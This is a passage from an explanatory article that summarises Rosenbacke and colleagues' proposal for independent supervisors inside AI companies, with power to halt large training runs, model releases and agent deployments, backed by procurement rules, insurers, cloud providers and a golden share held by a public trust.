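Other outsiders can act without waiting for a new law or owning a share. Rosenbacke and colleagues want hospitals and banks, before signing a contract, to ask the developer who can stop its system, and they want governments to write the same question into their purchasing rules. Insurers could make independent supervision a condition of cover, and cloud providers could make it a condition of supplying computing power. A large government buyer has much more influence over a developer than a single hospital does. Cloud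 providers could do the most, because developers need their computing power to train large models. But two of them, Amazon and Google, also own stock in Anthropic and would lose money if its models were late.

All of these outsiders can withhold something from a developer, but Rosenbacke and colleagues find that at most developers, none of them can order the company to stop. They propose a supervisor inside each company, paid from a common fund, who could halt very large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and the use of autonomous agents outside a secure test environment. To avoid penalising the first company to agree, this power would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed. Their evidence consists of comparisons with older institutions such as bank supervision. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have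 a professional interest in the idea.

They acknowledge that a developer could withdraw from the contract when a stop becomes expensive. A golden share held by a public trust could make that harder if the charter required the trust's consent to leave the contract. The trust's committee would then have to decide only whether the company should be free to dismiss its supervisor, a question ordinary citizens can judge without reading test results.
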